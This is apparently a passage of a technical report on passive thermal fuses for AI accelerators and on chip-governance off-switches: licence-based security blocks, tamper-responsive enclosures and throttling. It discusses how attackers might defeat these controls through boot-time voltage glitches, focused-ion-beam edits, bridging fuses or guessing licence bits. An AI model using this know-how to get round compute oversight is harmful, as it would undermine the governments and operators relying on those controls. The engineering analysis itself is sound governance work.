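Sensors and settings can also be wrong. nvidia-smi reports the intended fan speed, which NVIDIA notes won't match the actual speed if something is blocking the fan. Broadcom supplies default temperature thresholds for its memory monitor but tells customers to review them and change them where necessary, so a customer's mistake could leave the memory poorly protected. On the C600, all four steps depend on sensing inside the same chip. If the readings are 20 °C too low, the firmware removes the power at a true temperature of 112 °C and the hardware reset comes at 117 °C.

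A passive fuse wouldn't depend on the active layers' sensors, firmware or power supply, so a fault in any of them wouldn't disable it. It would have to open at a higher temperature than the board reaches when the active layers are working, or it would permanently disable accelerators that only needed to slow down.

### The processors without a heat sink

In 2001 the hardware review site Tom's Hardware tested what happens when a processor suddenly loses its cooling. For *Hot Spot*, the site pulled the heat sinks off four desktop processors, two from Intel and two from AMD, while each was running the game Quake III Arena.

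When Tom's Hardware tested processors without heat sinks, Intel's Pentium 4 throttled its clock and kept running. The older Pentium III had a simpler protection that stopped it at a set temperature. It hung after a few seconds but worked normally once the testers put the heat sink back and restarted the computer. Both AMD Athlons failed permanently within a fraction of a second.

The newer of the two, the Athlon MP, had a temperature-sensing diode, and the testers chose a motherboard that could use it. But the diode could track a rise of only about 1 °C per second, according to Tom's Hardware, which might be enough for a failing fan but not for a heat sink that has fallen off. The site speculated that AMD included the diode mainly for the laptop version of the chip.

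A rough calculation shows why this was far too slow. The silicon in such a processor weighs about a fifth of a gram. At about 70 W and with no heat sink, its temperature rises by about 500 °C per second at first. Modern accelerators contain far more silicon but also use far more power, so one whose cold plate came off would heat at a similar rate. In the earlier example of a stopped pump, the temperature rose by only about 5 °C per second because the copper plate was still attached and absorbed the heat.

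A thermal fuse on the motherboard couldn't have saved either Athlon. The silicon would have failed long before enough heat passed through the processor's package and into the fuse to melt its pellet. The site thought a dead processor that was still drawing current could damage the motherboard, and at best the fuse might have cut the supply before that happened. Only a sensor on or very near the chip can respond quickly enough to the loss of a heat sink.

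### The Ryzen burnouts

Protection built into a chip can fail along with the chip. In spring 2023 some of AMD's Ryzen 7000 desktop processors burned out, and owners posted photographs of bulging chips and scorched sockets. According to press reports at the time, motherboards supplied too much voltage to one part of the processor, in some cases after the owner turned on a setting for faster memory. Reportedly, the excess voltage could destroy the processor's temperature sensors and thermal protection, and the damaged chip then kept drawing current and getting hotter. AMD responded with motherboard firmware that capped that voltage at 1.3 V.

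A passive fuse would have had a better chance here than in 2001, because the heating seems to have lasted long enough to deform the chip and burn the socket, and a voltage fault inside the processor could not have disabled a separate pellet. The processor was already ruined by then, so the fuse could only have limited the damage to the motherboard and reduced the risk of fire. The fuse would have had to be very close to the socket, because the burns were small and a fuse a few centimetres away might never have got hot enough to open.

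## Building a passive thermal fuse into an accelerator

Several companies already sell thermal fuses small enough to solder onto a circuit board beside a hot component. These fuses are mainly for cars, where they protect the electronics behind cooling fans, glow plugs and power steering, but some companies also list servers as a use. A designer could buy one for a dollar or two. It is harder to find a place on an accelerator's board where the fuse can carry the current, sit close to whatever overheats and open before the damage is done.

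### Surviving the solder oven

Factories attach most components by reflow soldering. A machine sets the parts on dabs of solder paste, and the whole board passes through an oven at up to 260 °C. The usual lead-free solder melts at about 217 °C, so an ordinary thermal fuse meant to open at 210 °C would open in the oven. According to Electronic Specifier's *TE Circuit Protection's New RTP Devices Offer Reflowable Thermal Protection*, factories have to attach older fuses with wire leads afterwards, in a separate step. Newer surface-mounted fuses can go through the oven because they don't respond to heat until someone arms them.

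TE Connectivity's *Reflowable Thermal Protection Solutions for Power Electronics Designs in Rugged Environments* describes a thermal fuse called the RTP200. A technician arms it by sending a pulse of current through a third terminal, either 5 A for about 0.02 seconds or 2 A for about 0.2 seconds. The pulse breaks an internal connection, raising the resistance at that terminal from 0.3 ohms to more than 10,000 ohms. Once armed, the fuse opens permanently when its inside reaches about 205 °C.

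The Swiss company Schurter uses a button instead. According to its *SMD thermal fuse for high currents*, the button should be pressed about 1.1 mm into the housing with a force of at most 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. The joint that later melts is inside the housing.

The American company Littelfuse also arms its fuse by pressing a cap, but the solder joint that melts also holds the part on the board. Littelfuse's *High Current Reflowable Thermal Protection Mini Device* (2019) therefore specifies the solder paste, an alloy of 96.5% tin, 3% silver and 0.5% copper. A different alloy would change the temperature at which the fuse opens, as impure tin did in boiler plugs. Schurter, which sells the competing part, objects in its training slides, *RTS Reflowable Thermal Switch* (2019), that any electric arc would form right against the circuit board. Despite Schurter's commercial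 interest, the objection follows from the design of Littelfuse's fuse.

If the factory forgets to arm the fuse, the board still works normally, because an unarmed fuse carries current just as an armed one does, but it has no working thermal fuse. An inspector can see whether someone has pressed the arming button or, on the RTP200, measure the resistance at the arming terminal, so this fault is easier to find than oxide inside a boiler plug.

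The main ratings of five of these parts are as follows:

| Fuse | Opens at | Highest normal temperature | Direct-current voltage | Current it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TE RTP140 | 135–145 °C | 105 °C | 32 V | 25 A at 23 °C, 12 A at 105 °C |
| Schurter RTS, lower version | Above 175 °C | 125 °C | Up to 60 V, but breaking capacity specified only at 24 V | Up to 130 A |
| TE RTP200 | 200–207 °C | 175 °C | 32 V | 34 A at 23 °C, 28 A at 100 °C, 10 A at 175 °C |
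| Schurter RTS, higher version | Above 210 °C | 150 °C | Up to 60 V | Up to 130 A |
| Littelfuse HCRTP-mini-B | 212–228 °C | 150 °C | 16 V | 90 A at 23 °C, 45 A at 140 °C |

The RTP140's current and temperature limits come from TE Connectivity's *Reflowable Thermal Protection Device* (2012), which covers the alternating-current version. Electronic Specifier gives the voltage of the direct-current version. The 130 A figure for the two Schurter parts comes from Schurter's *Thermal fuse with low tripping temperature* (2021), and the Littelfuse ratings come from Littelfuse's *HCRTP-mini-B Reflowable Thermal Protectors* (2023).

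The current ratings fall as the board gets hotter because the current also heats the fuse. An RTP200 carrying 34 A through its 0.6 milliohms produces about 0.7 W. That heat hardly matters on a cool board, but it could open the fuse on a hot one. The ratings also depend on how much copper the designer puts around the part to carry heat away.

All these fuses guard against thermal runaway, in which a failing power transistor heats up, its resistance rises, and the higher resistance makes it hotter still. According to Schurter's slides, this can happen at a normal current, so an ordinary overcurrent fuse may never blow. An electronic fuse also relies on a power transistor, which could fail in the same way. In *Schurter RTS Reflowable Thermal Switch Fuses*, the distributor Mouser advertises "physical protection in cases where all software-based security measures have failed", which is close to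 what people want from an AI off-switch. EE World Online gives a price of $2.33 per fuse for an order of 100.

### Finding a current the fuse can carry

Power usually reaches an accelerator in stages, as *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi, 2026) describes. Supplies in the rack produce 48 to 54 V, a converter on the board reduces this to about 12 V, and voltage regulators beside the processor reduce it again to between 0.6 and 0.8 V. The power stays nearly the same at each stage, so the current rises as the voltage falls.

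| Where the fuse goes | Current for a 1,000 W chip | Current for a 2,300 W chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply, 0.8 V | 1,250 A | 2,875 A |
| Intermediate supply, 12 V | 83 A | 192 A |
| Board input, 54 V | 19 A | 43 A |
| Board input in newer racks, 800 V | 1.3 A | 2.9 A |

These figures ignore converter losses and treat all the power as passing through one supply. The larger chip matches the unofficial rating that Tom's Hardware reported for NVIDIA's Rubin.

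A fuse in the 0.8 V supply is impractical. A single RTP200 carrying 1,250 A would dissipate about 940 W, almost as much as the chip. Littelfuse's part has a much lower resistance, but the supply would need 14 in parallel on a cool board and 28 at 140 °C. Those 28 would cover about 15 square centimetres, nearly twice the area of a large GPU die, in the most crowded part of the board.

They would also lengthen the current's path to the processor, which engineers are trying to shorten. According to Zahner and colleagues, the current can change by 2,000 A in a microsecond, and inductance in the path makes the voltage dip during such a change. In their simulations, moving the regulator from 50 mm away to directly beneath the chip cut the inductance of this path by nearly half.

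At 12 V, a 1,000 W chip needs 83 A. Littelfuse's part can carry this at room temperature but not on a hot board, so a designer would use two in parallel, which Schurter also suggests when one fuse isn't enough. The power then stays on until both have opened, but once the first opens, the second carries the whole current and heats up faster.

The 54 V input is the best place for the fuse in today's racks, because the current is only 19 A. A fuse with a resistance of 0.1 milliohms would waste less than 0.05 W. But 54 V direct current rules out most of the parts, because when two contacts separate, the current can keep jumping the gap as an arc. Alternating current helps put the arc out by falling to zero a hundred or more times a second. Direct current doesn't fall to zero this way, and a higher voltage sustains a longer arc. TE rates the alternating-current RTP140 at 250 V, but that doesn't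 show it can interrupt 54 V direct current, and TE rates the direct-current version at only 32 V.

Of the five parts in the table, only Schurter's higher-temperature version has a specified breaking capacity at the right voltage (260 A at 52 V and 170 A at 60 V). Littelfuse has since released a 60 V fuse for 48 V systems, and its *60VDC High Current Reflowable Thermal Protector Mini* lists servers as one application. Either fuse would still need an ordinary overcurrent fuse in front of it, because a short circuit across a rack supply could draw far more than 260 A.

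Newer racks make the choice harder because they can use an 800 V direct-current supply, which none of the fuses above can interrupt. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that NVIDIA presented its Vera Rubin racks with such a supply. NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* (2026) describes a power rack, due in the second half of 2026, that lets older buildings feed 800 V to neighbouring racks from their existing alternating supply. According to NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories*, the company's coming Kyber design takes 800 V all the way to the compute node, where a single converter beside the GPU reduces it to 12 V. The designer could put several fuses in parallel on the 12 V side, where a 2,300 W chip draws 192 A, but the converter and the GPU are so close together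 that there may be no room.

Alternatively, the fuse can carry a small control current instead of the main one. It would sit in the electromagnet circuit of a contactor, a heavy switch that the electromagnet holds closed against a spring. When the fuse opens, the magnet loses its current and the spring pulls the contacts apart. Electric cars already use contactors to disconnect 800 V batteries. As with a simple thermal fuse, heat triggers the disconnection and a spring performs it, and the arrangement is fail-safe against a broken wire but not against welded contacts.

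The fuse could also cut the supply to the chip that controls the 800 V converter. Converters of this type normally pass power through a transformer, which works only while transistors switch the current rapidly back and forth. Without the controller, the switching stops and no power passes through, even if one of the transistors has failed as a short circuit. This approach takes less space than a contactor but works only if the controller has no other power source.

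### Choosing the opening temperature

The fuse must stay closed at every temperature the accelerator reaches in normal use, and open before the chip or board is badly damaged. Normal temperatures are fairly low. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) cites measurements of 50 to 72 °C on air-cooled accelerators running AI workloads. *A Physics-Aware Framework for Short-Term GPU Power Forecasting of AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the GPUs in a large set of usage data from MIT's Supercloud cluster never reached their limits of 80 to 90 °C.

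The active layers throttle most accelerators near 90 °C and shut them down between 92 and 120 °C, so the fuse should open above that range. Most fuses on sale open near 200 °C, about 100 °C above the shutdown range. Littelfuse says its fuses open at temperatures "much higher than the maximum safe operating temperatures" of the circuits around them. These fuses keep a failed component from setting fire to the board or melting the solder on nearby components, but by the time they open, the component itself is usually ruined.

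The gap is wider than it looks, because the fuse is on the board and the heat is in the chip. For slow heating, a simple approximation is:

fuse temperature = coolant temperature + coupling × (junction temperature − coolant temperature)

Here the coupling is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the copper and the distance between chip and fuse. With coolant at 45 °C and two assumed values for the coupling, the fuse would open at these junction temperatures:

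| Fuse opens at | Junction temperature, coupling 0.8 | Junction temperature, coupling 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 °C | 164 °C | 235 °C |
| 175 °C | 208 °C | 305 °C |
| 210 °C | 251 °C | 375 °C |

If silicon starts to suffer lasting damage at around 150 °C (an illustrative figure), none of these fuses would save the chip. TE's 140 °C part comes closest, but it is rated for 32 V and can't break the 54 V supply.

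Metals that melt at lower temperatures are easy to find. *Use of Bismuth in Fusible Alloys* (Thompson, 1930), a circular from the US Bureau of Standards, lists mixtures of bismuth, lead, tin and cadmium that melt at about 70 °C. A mixture of bismuth, lead and tin melts at 96 °C, one of bismuth and lead at 125 °C, and one of bismuth and tin at 135 °C. European rules now restrict lead and cadmium in most electronics, which excludes many of the older alloys, but bismuth–tin is still available, as is indium–tin, which melts at about 118 °C.

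The alloy's exact recipe matters because, as Thompson explains, only pure metals, compounds and eutectics (mixtures in particular proportions) melt at one sharp temperature, while other alloys soften gradually over a range. Published melting points were also unreliable in 1930. Figures for the same standard recipe for Wood's metal, a well-known fusible alloy, ranged from 60.5 to about 75 °C, and a French study of 1922 had found that many such alloys became fully liquid only well above their stated melting points. A fuse maker would therefore have to measure how each alloy melts.

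Suppose the coupling is 0.5 and the coolant is at 45 °C. The Alveo U55C shuts down at a junction temperature of 107 °C, when the fuse is at 76 °C. When the junction is at 150 °C, the fuse is at about 98 °C. The 96 °C alloy falls just inside this range and opens at a junction temperature of 147 °C. But if the building supplies coolant at 20 °C, the same fuse stays closed until the junction reaches 172 °C.

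Stronger coupling makes the choice much easier. At a coupling of 0.8, the indium–tin alloy would open when the junction reached about 136 °C, and colder coolant would raise this temperature by only 6 °C. An accelerator running at 85 °C would keep the fuse at 77 °C, about 40 °C below its melting point.

That margin matters because solder creeps, meaning it slowly stretches under a steady force even well below its melting point. In a spring-loaded fuse, the spring pulls on the joint for years. This is probably one reason manufacturers leave a wide margin between the highest normal temperature and the lowest opening temperature, from 25 °C on the RTP200 to about 60 °C on the Littelfuse part and the hotter Schurter part. A 118 °C fuse with a 25 °C margin could work at up to 93 °C, which is enough for this example. With a 60 °C margin, it could work only up to 58 °C, and ordinary use would wear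 it out. A lower-melting alloy could therefore close much of the gap, but only in a purpose-made fuse with very good thermal contact, which its maker would have to test for years at working temperature.

### How fast the heat arrives

A fuse with the right opening temperature can still open too late. When cooling stops, the chip's temperature at first rises at a rate equal to the power divided by the heat capacity, which is the energy needed to raise the temperature by one degree. The heat capacity depends on how much metal and water is still attached to the chip.

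The fuse's temperature lags behind that of its surroundings. Its time constant is roughly its heat capacity multiplied by the thermal resistance between it and its surroundings. If the surroundings warm at a steady rate for several time constants, the lag in degrees equals the heating rate times the time constant. Schurter's fuse weighs 0.75 g, so its heat capacity is perhaps 0.4 J/°C. Inside the RTP200, the resistance from the solder pad to the melting element is only 0.5 °C per watt. A fuse that small, mounted directly on the hot copper, could respond in well under a second. If the heat had to pass through circuit board with an assumed resistance of 25 °C per watt, the time constant would be about 10 seconds.

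For a 1,000 W chip, this gives:

| What the chip's heat goes into | Heat capacity | Heating rate | Lag with a time constant of 1 s | Lag with a time constant of 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare die | 1 J/°C | 1,000 °C/s | Die fails first | Die fails first |
| Die and 0.5 kg copper cold plate | 190 J/°C | 5.3 °C/s | 5 °C | 53 °C |
| One-eighth of a liquid-cooled server | 1,500 J/°C | 0.7 °C/s | 0.7 °C | 7 °C |

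The first two heat capacities are illustrative. The last comes from *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026), which uses 12,000 J/°C for a server with eight GPUs, including the cold plates, pipes and water.

A fuse on the board is far too slow to protect the die if the cold plate falls off. The die warms by 100 °C in a tenth of a second, while a fuse with a time constant of 10 seconds warms by about half a degree. A board fuse would also have been too slow for the Athlon processors that lost their heat sinks.

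The fuse works better if the pump stops but the plate stays attached. Suppose the plate and the fuse both start at 70 °C, every active layer of protection has failed, and the chip keeps drawing 1,000 W. A 140 °C fuse with a time constant of 1 second opens after about 14 seconds, when the plate is at 145 °C. With a time constant of 10 seconds, it opens after 22 seconds, when the plate is at 187 °C. A 210 °C fuse with the same 10-second time constant takes 36 seconds, by which time the plate is at about 260 °C, well above the melting point of the solder on the board. The junction would be even hotter, so the chip would probably have failed before any of these fuses opened.

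This calculation leaves out the liquid trapped in the plate. Once the liquid boils, it keeps the metal near the liquid's boiling point, just as the water in a locomotive boiler cools the crown of the firebox. Boiling away 50 g of water takes about 113,000 J, or nearly two minutes at 1,000 W. During that time the plate might stay near 105 °C. With a thermal resistance of 0.03 °C per watt between junction and plate, the junction would then be at 135 °C. A 140 °C fuse on the plate would stay closed until the plate boiled dry.

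A larger mass of metal takes longer to overheat, but the extra time can still be short. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers a 25 kg computing module in space that draws 5 kW and loses its coolant. The module heats by 0.4 °C per second and uses up a 25 °C margin in about a minute. The paper concludes that hardware must cut the power within a few seconds at most, because moving the work to another machine takes too long. A passive fuse with a time constant of 10 seconds would be slow by this standard, even if it opened at the ideal temperature.

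### One fuse senses one spot

The best electrical position for the fuse may be far from the best thermal position. The 54 V supply enters the board at a connector, while most of the heat comes from the processor and the regulators around it. TE Connectivity tells designers to mount the RTP200 on the same piece of copper as the component it protects, with a thick, wide connection between them. Designers should also keep other copper layers out from under the fuse, because those layers would draw off its heat.

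That is practical for one transistor, but a regulator that supplies 1,250 A divides the current among many power stages around the processor, or 25 if each carries an assumed 50 A. In some circuits one fuse can protect several transistors that share a copper pad, but TE warns designers to check that the fuse responds properly to each of them.

A circuit board conducts heat poorly outside its copper. Suppose the temperature rise falls to a third every 3 cm, which is plausible for a board with plenty of copper and some airflow. If a regulator fails and reaches 250 °C on a board that is otherwise at 50 °C, a fuse 6 cm away reaches only about 72 °C. The board could char near the regulator while a fuse rated to open at 140 °C stayed closed.

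Vehicles that run on compressed gas have had the same problem, with worse consequences. A hydrogen tank has a relief device that opens when it reaches around 110 °C, to let the gas out before a fire can weaken the tank. The device is usually at one end of the tank, and the carbon-fibre wall conducts heat badly, so a small fire under the other end can weaken the wall while the device is still cool. In 2007 a natural-gas tank in a burning Honda Civic in Seattle burst after the fire heated part of the tank without opening its relief device.

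Regulators responded by changing the test. Under the United Nations' 2013 technical regulation for hydrogen vehicles, the test fire first heats one section of the tank, away from the relief device, then spreads along the tank's length. Manufacturers can pass by adding relief devices, shielding the tank or running a heat-sensitive line along it. A similar test for an accelerator would heat one voltage regulator at a time, starting with the one furthest from the fuse.

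The fuse's position also determines which cooling faults it can detect. A fuse on the cold plate warms up when the pump stops. But if the plate comes slightly loose and the chip keeps drawing 1,000 W, the same heat still crosses the gap, so the plate stays at about the same temperature while the chip gets hotter. If the plate comes off completely, the plate cools down. A fuse on the circuit board beneath the chip is more likely to detect a loose plate, but it responds more slowly.

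A designer could cover more of the board with a chain of small fuses in the contactor's coil circuit, one at each likely hot spot. If any of them opened, the contactor would cut the power to the whole board. Each fuse would carry only the coil's small current, so the main power path could stay short. But each extra fuse could also creep open or break, turning off a healthy accelerator. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of doing so in a year, a chain of 25 would turn off about one board in 400.

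### Destroying the chip instead

A board fuse only disconnects the power, and someone with a soldering iron could bridge it. A more drastic design would use the heat to destroy the chip itself, so that restoring power would not make it work again.

Researchers have built small electronic devices that destroy themselves when heated. In 2015 a team at the University of Illinois reported circuits coated in wax that held tiny droplets of acid. When the wax melted, the acid dissolved the circuits' magnesium wiring. In 2017 researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia attached very thin silicon chips to a polymer that swells to several times its volume above about 80 °C. The swelling cracked the silicon within seconds.

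A signal triggered the Saudi devices by turning on small electric heaters. The polymer responds to heat from any source, so in principle a fault could set it off without a signal. But an accelerator can reach 80 °C in normal operation, so it would need a material that swells at a much higher temperature. Its silicon is also much thicker than the silicon in those experiments, and acid on the surface would be slow to reach its wiring, which is mostly copper buried under layers of insulation.

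The destructive layer would also impede cooling if it sat between the chip and the cold plate. A polymer film 0.1 mm thick covering an 800 mm² die has a thermal resistance of roughly 0.6 °C per watt. At 1,000 W, it would raise the junction temperature by about 600 °C and destroy the chip on first use. The layer would therefore have to go around the edges or on the underside, where thousands of electrical connections already take up space.

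## How chip governance proposals would switch a chip off

Proposals for governing AI through its chips mostly concern stolen accelerators and forbidden computation, so their off-switches respond to licences, signatures and signs of intrusion, and hardly ever to heat. Such features are usually called hardware-enabled mechanisms, meaning features built into AI chips or their enclosures to monitor, verify or restrict how people use them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), an overview that grew out of an August 2024 workshop, covers reports of how much computing a training run used, limits on how many chips can work together, checks on where a chip is, and offline licensing, in which a chip runs only while it holds a valid licence.

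Some of these proposals cannot stop a chip by themselves. A location check has a trigger but no actuator. It can reveal that a chip is in the wrong country, but someone else then has to act on that information.

### A licence that runs out

The most detailed design for a complete switch comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. James Petrie had earlier proposed a version in firmware, which would be quicker to introduce. But a chip checks the signature on its firmware at one place and one moment, when it starts up, and an attacker who disturbs the supply voltage at exactly that moment can sometimes make the chip accept a forgery. The 2025 design repeats the check in thousands of places. It scatters small circuits called security blocks across the chip, and each one works as follows:

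1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the block holds back a piece of logic that the chip needs.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce. The chip sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to an authoriser such as a regulator or a group of governments.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a private key to sign a licence for that one number and sends the licence back.
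4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the factory has wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Every operation that the block lets through reduces the allowance by one.
6. At zero, the block stops its piece of logic until another valid licence arrives.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. Petrie assumes that a million chips have a thousand blocks each and that every block receives two licences a day for five years. That makes about 3.7 trillion licences, and the chance that a new number matches any of the old ones is about one in 10²⁶.

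The logic behind each block can be as simple as doing part of an addition, or sending a packet of data left or right depending on the first bit of its address. A chip with even a few such parts missing gives wrong answers, so an attacker would have to get past most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Petrie's layout reverses the usual situation in computer security, where an attacker needs to succeed only once.

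The blocks take up little room. Petrie estimates that each one needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them in the circuit that checks signatures, which has about 9,000 logic gates. An NVIDIA H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or about 0.5% of the total.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) calls 40,000 transistors a tight budget once designers add protection against voltage glitches and against attackers who read secrets from a circuit's power use. Protection against reading secrets matters less here, because a block that only checks signatures holds no secret. Even if each block needed three times as many transistors, ten thousand blocks would occupy only 1.5% of an H100, so the added protection would make the design more expensive but hardly impractical.

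#### Why silence turns the chip off

Petrie's block is a deadman's switch, which turns a system off unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run. He chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, behind metal shielding and disconnected from the internet. A smuggler could block an "off" signal by unplugging a network cable, but doing so to a chip with a deadman's switch stops its licences from arriving, and the chip soon turns off.

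Starting the allowance at zero also makes theft less useful, because a thief normally has to unplug an accelerator to move it, and the chip then needs a new licence before it can do any work. However, the allowance counts operations, not hours, so if the chip stays in place and powered on, an allowance meant for a week of heavy use lasts four weeks at a quarter of the load.

Petrie's deadman's switch is fail-safe against a lost connection and a lost power supply, but it is an active device because every step needs electricity and working logic. A thermal fuse has the opposite default, since the board runs until heat opens the fuse, even if the connection is lost.

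It also depends on the authoriser's private key. Anyone who stole the key could license any chip, and destroying every copy would eventually shut down all the chips. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to cooperate to use the key and keeping encrypted backups in different places. Licences that last for days would give people time to repair a broken network connection, but the authoriser would then take longer to stop a chip by withholding its next licence.

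An attacker with physical access to the chip could try to edit its wiring with a focused ion beam, a laboratory machine that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale. Most of the common machines are too coarse to edit the features of a modern accelerator, and the attacker would need thousands of precise edits for each chip. Ansari agrees that such attacks do not scale, even for a government with its own laboratories, and considers a back door added during design or manufacture the more serious threat. Petrie proposes checking for back doors by auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips.

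He also recommends mixing several types of block, in case one has an unknown flaw. The simplest type uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authoriser a copy. Each licence must contain 50 of those bits, which the block chooses at random. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 in a new licence. Trying all 2²⁵ combinations would take about a year if the block allows one attempt per second.

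A fault in a block could stop a chip that its owner is entitled to use. The chips must send their random numbers out of the building, about 10 kB at a time by Petrie's estimate, or 160 kB if a chip has 10,000 blocks. Operators who keep a data centre disconnected from all networks may not want to send out anything they can't read.

### An enclosure that can disable its own chip

Petrie's blocks control whether a chip runs, but they can't detect what it is computing, so a licensed chip could take part in a training run larger than a treaty allows. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that could detect this. The design seals the accelerator in an enclosure with a second, smaller computer called a guarantee processor, through which all data and instructions pass. The guarantee processor could, for example, count the operations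 in a training run and stop the run if it exceeds a limit. It could also act as another deadman's switch by blocking the chip if nobody had installed an authorised firmware update for three months.

The trigger here is software that people can change. Petrie and colleagues regard this as an advantage because rules for AI will need revision, and they suggest that a change could require the consent of several governments. But everyone involved has to trust the guarantee processor and whoever is allowed to update it, so the design would be open for anyone to inspect. The companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), suggests using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority result.

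The enclosure is meant to stop someone with tools from disconnecting the guarantee processor. A fine conductor runs back and forth through the wall, and a circuit measures its electrical properties, which change if someone drills through it. Additional sensors could detect radiation, lasers, voltage glitches, and abnormal or rapidly changing temperatures. A battery keeps them running when the power is off.

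When the sensors detect an intrusion, the enclosure erases the chip's secret keys. It can also disable the accelerator permanently, and Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do so:

- **Capacitors** charge up during normal operation and then discharge into the chip at a voltage high enough to destroy it. A maker could add these to an existing accelerator.
- **One-time programmable fuses** are microscopic elements that an electrical pulse changes permanently. The chip works only if thousands or millions of them are in the right state, and the pulse scrambles them. The designers have to build these into the chip from the beginning.
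- **Nanothermite**, a powder that burns extremely hot, sits on the chip's surface until a small electrical pulse ignites it. Petrie and Aarne call this option more experimental.

One-time programmable fuses have little in common with thermal fuses except the name. A circuit programs them with a deliberate electrical pulse, and they store information instead of carrying the board's supply current. Even the nanothermite, which destroys the chip with heat, is triggered by an electrical signal.

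Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response completely separate from the guarantee processor so that, like a thermal fuse, it cannot be triggered remotely. An attacker who took over the guarantee processor might be able to stop the accelerators but could not make them self-destruct.

Petrie and Aarne also discuss an enclosure that needs no battery. The chip derives its secret key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure wall, which serves as a physically unclonable function. Breaking the wall changes those variations and ruins the key. Like the fusible plug, this design needs no powered sensor to detect the intrusion, because the intrusion itself does the damage. But the chip needs several seconds to derive the key, so an attack might succeed before the next check. Losing the key also stops the accelerator only if the accelerator needs something the key decrypts, such as its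 firmware, to run. A single employee who leaked a decrypted copy could make every stolen chip usable again.

For some agreements, an enclosure that reveals tampering without disabling the chip would be enough. If inspectors visit regularly, they can find a broken seal and report it. Permanent disablement matters when the owner might openly break the agreement and stop caring what inspectors find.

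#### Getting the heat out

A 1,200 W chip is harder to cool inside a sealed box. If the box's wall runs between the chip and its cold plate, it must be very thin and conduct heat well, because it adds thermal resistance, as a badly seated plate does. The wall can instead surround both the chip and the plate, but then the openings for the coolant pipes need protection. A third option is to keep a closed loop of liquid inside the box and transfer its heat to the building's coolant at the wall. The extra heat exchanger makes the coolant that reaches the chip a few degrees warmer.

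Repairs are another problem, because opening the enclosure to replace a failed part looks like tampering. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators in larger enclosures so that the rest can keep working after a few fail. By the same logic, a thermal fuse inside the enclosure would be very hard to bypass or replace.

### Temperature as a sign of attack

Makers of security hardware already use temperature as a trigger, but to protect against attackers rather than pump failures. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, devices that store secret keys and use them to encrypt or sign data. It takes its technical requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790 and defines four security levels.

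Extreme temperatures can help an attacker steal a key. Many memory chips lose their contents soon after the power goes off, but they do so much more slowly when very cold. An attacker may therefore chill a memory module to gain time to read it. Heat or cold can also make a processor produce errors that reveal something about the key.

At level 4, the highest, a module must have environmental failure protection. Its circuits monitor temperature and voltage. If either leaves the normal range, the module must shut down or immediately erase its unprotected secrets. At level 3, the maker can choose environmental failure testing instead. A laboratory heats the module towards 200 °C and cools it towards −100 °C, measuring the temperature at the sensitive parts inside. Each test ends when the module shuts down, erases its secrets or fails. The module passes if its security holds throughout.

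Environmental failure protection is active, meaning it needs a powered sensor, a circuit that compares the reading with a limit, and another that responds. A thermal fuse could not replace it, because the fuse never responds to cold. Cutting the power would also be the wrong response to a chilled memory chip, which keeps its contents for a while without power. The testing route is more flexible because it specifies a result rather than a particular circuit. In principle, a fuse that cut the power at a high temperature could help a module pass the hot half of the test.

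In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale that met level 4, the highest standard. They came from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though an older IBM device had been broken. These devices produce far less heat than an accelerator, which can heat up by several degrees a second when a pump stops. That might trigger a sensor designed to detect attacks from rapid changes in temperature. If the enclosure responded by blowing one-time programmable fuses, an ordinary cooling fault would destroy the accelerator.

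### Slowing the chip down instead

Ma and Forzani's throttling design, published at Princeton in July 2026, covers only the actuator. To choose what to restrict, they looked for parts of a GPU's memory system that AI models depend on heavily, and much more than other programs do.

A language model first reads the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes its answer piece by piece, which mostly involves fetching data from memory. Ma and Forzani simulated typical calculations from both phases on a model of NVIDIA's A100 and selected four restrictions. Two reduce the capacity or the output of the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares. Another delays the cache's responses, and the last limits access to the small memories inside each processing core.

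| Restriction at its strongest setting | Performance lost while reading the prompt | Performance lost while writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cache capacity cut to an eighth | 80% | 3% |
| Cache delay increased eightfold | 3% | 80% |
| Cache output cut to an eighth | 66% | 19% |
| Access to core memories cut to an eighth | 63% | 17% |

No single restriction works well in both phases, so a practical throttle would have to combine them. The combination would still need little extra hardware. The three cache restrictions need about 26,000 flip-flops, the circuits that store one bit each, and the fourth needs none. That estimate leaves out the circuit that checks whether a command to throttle is genuine.

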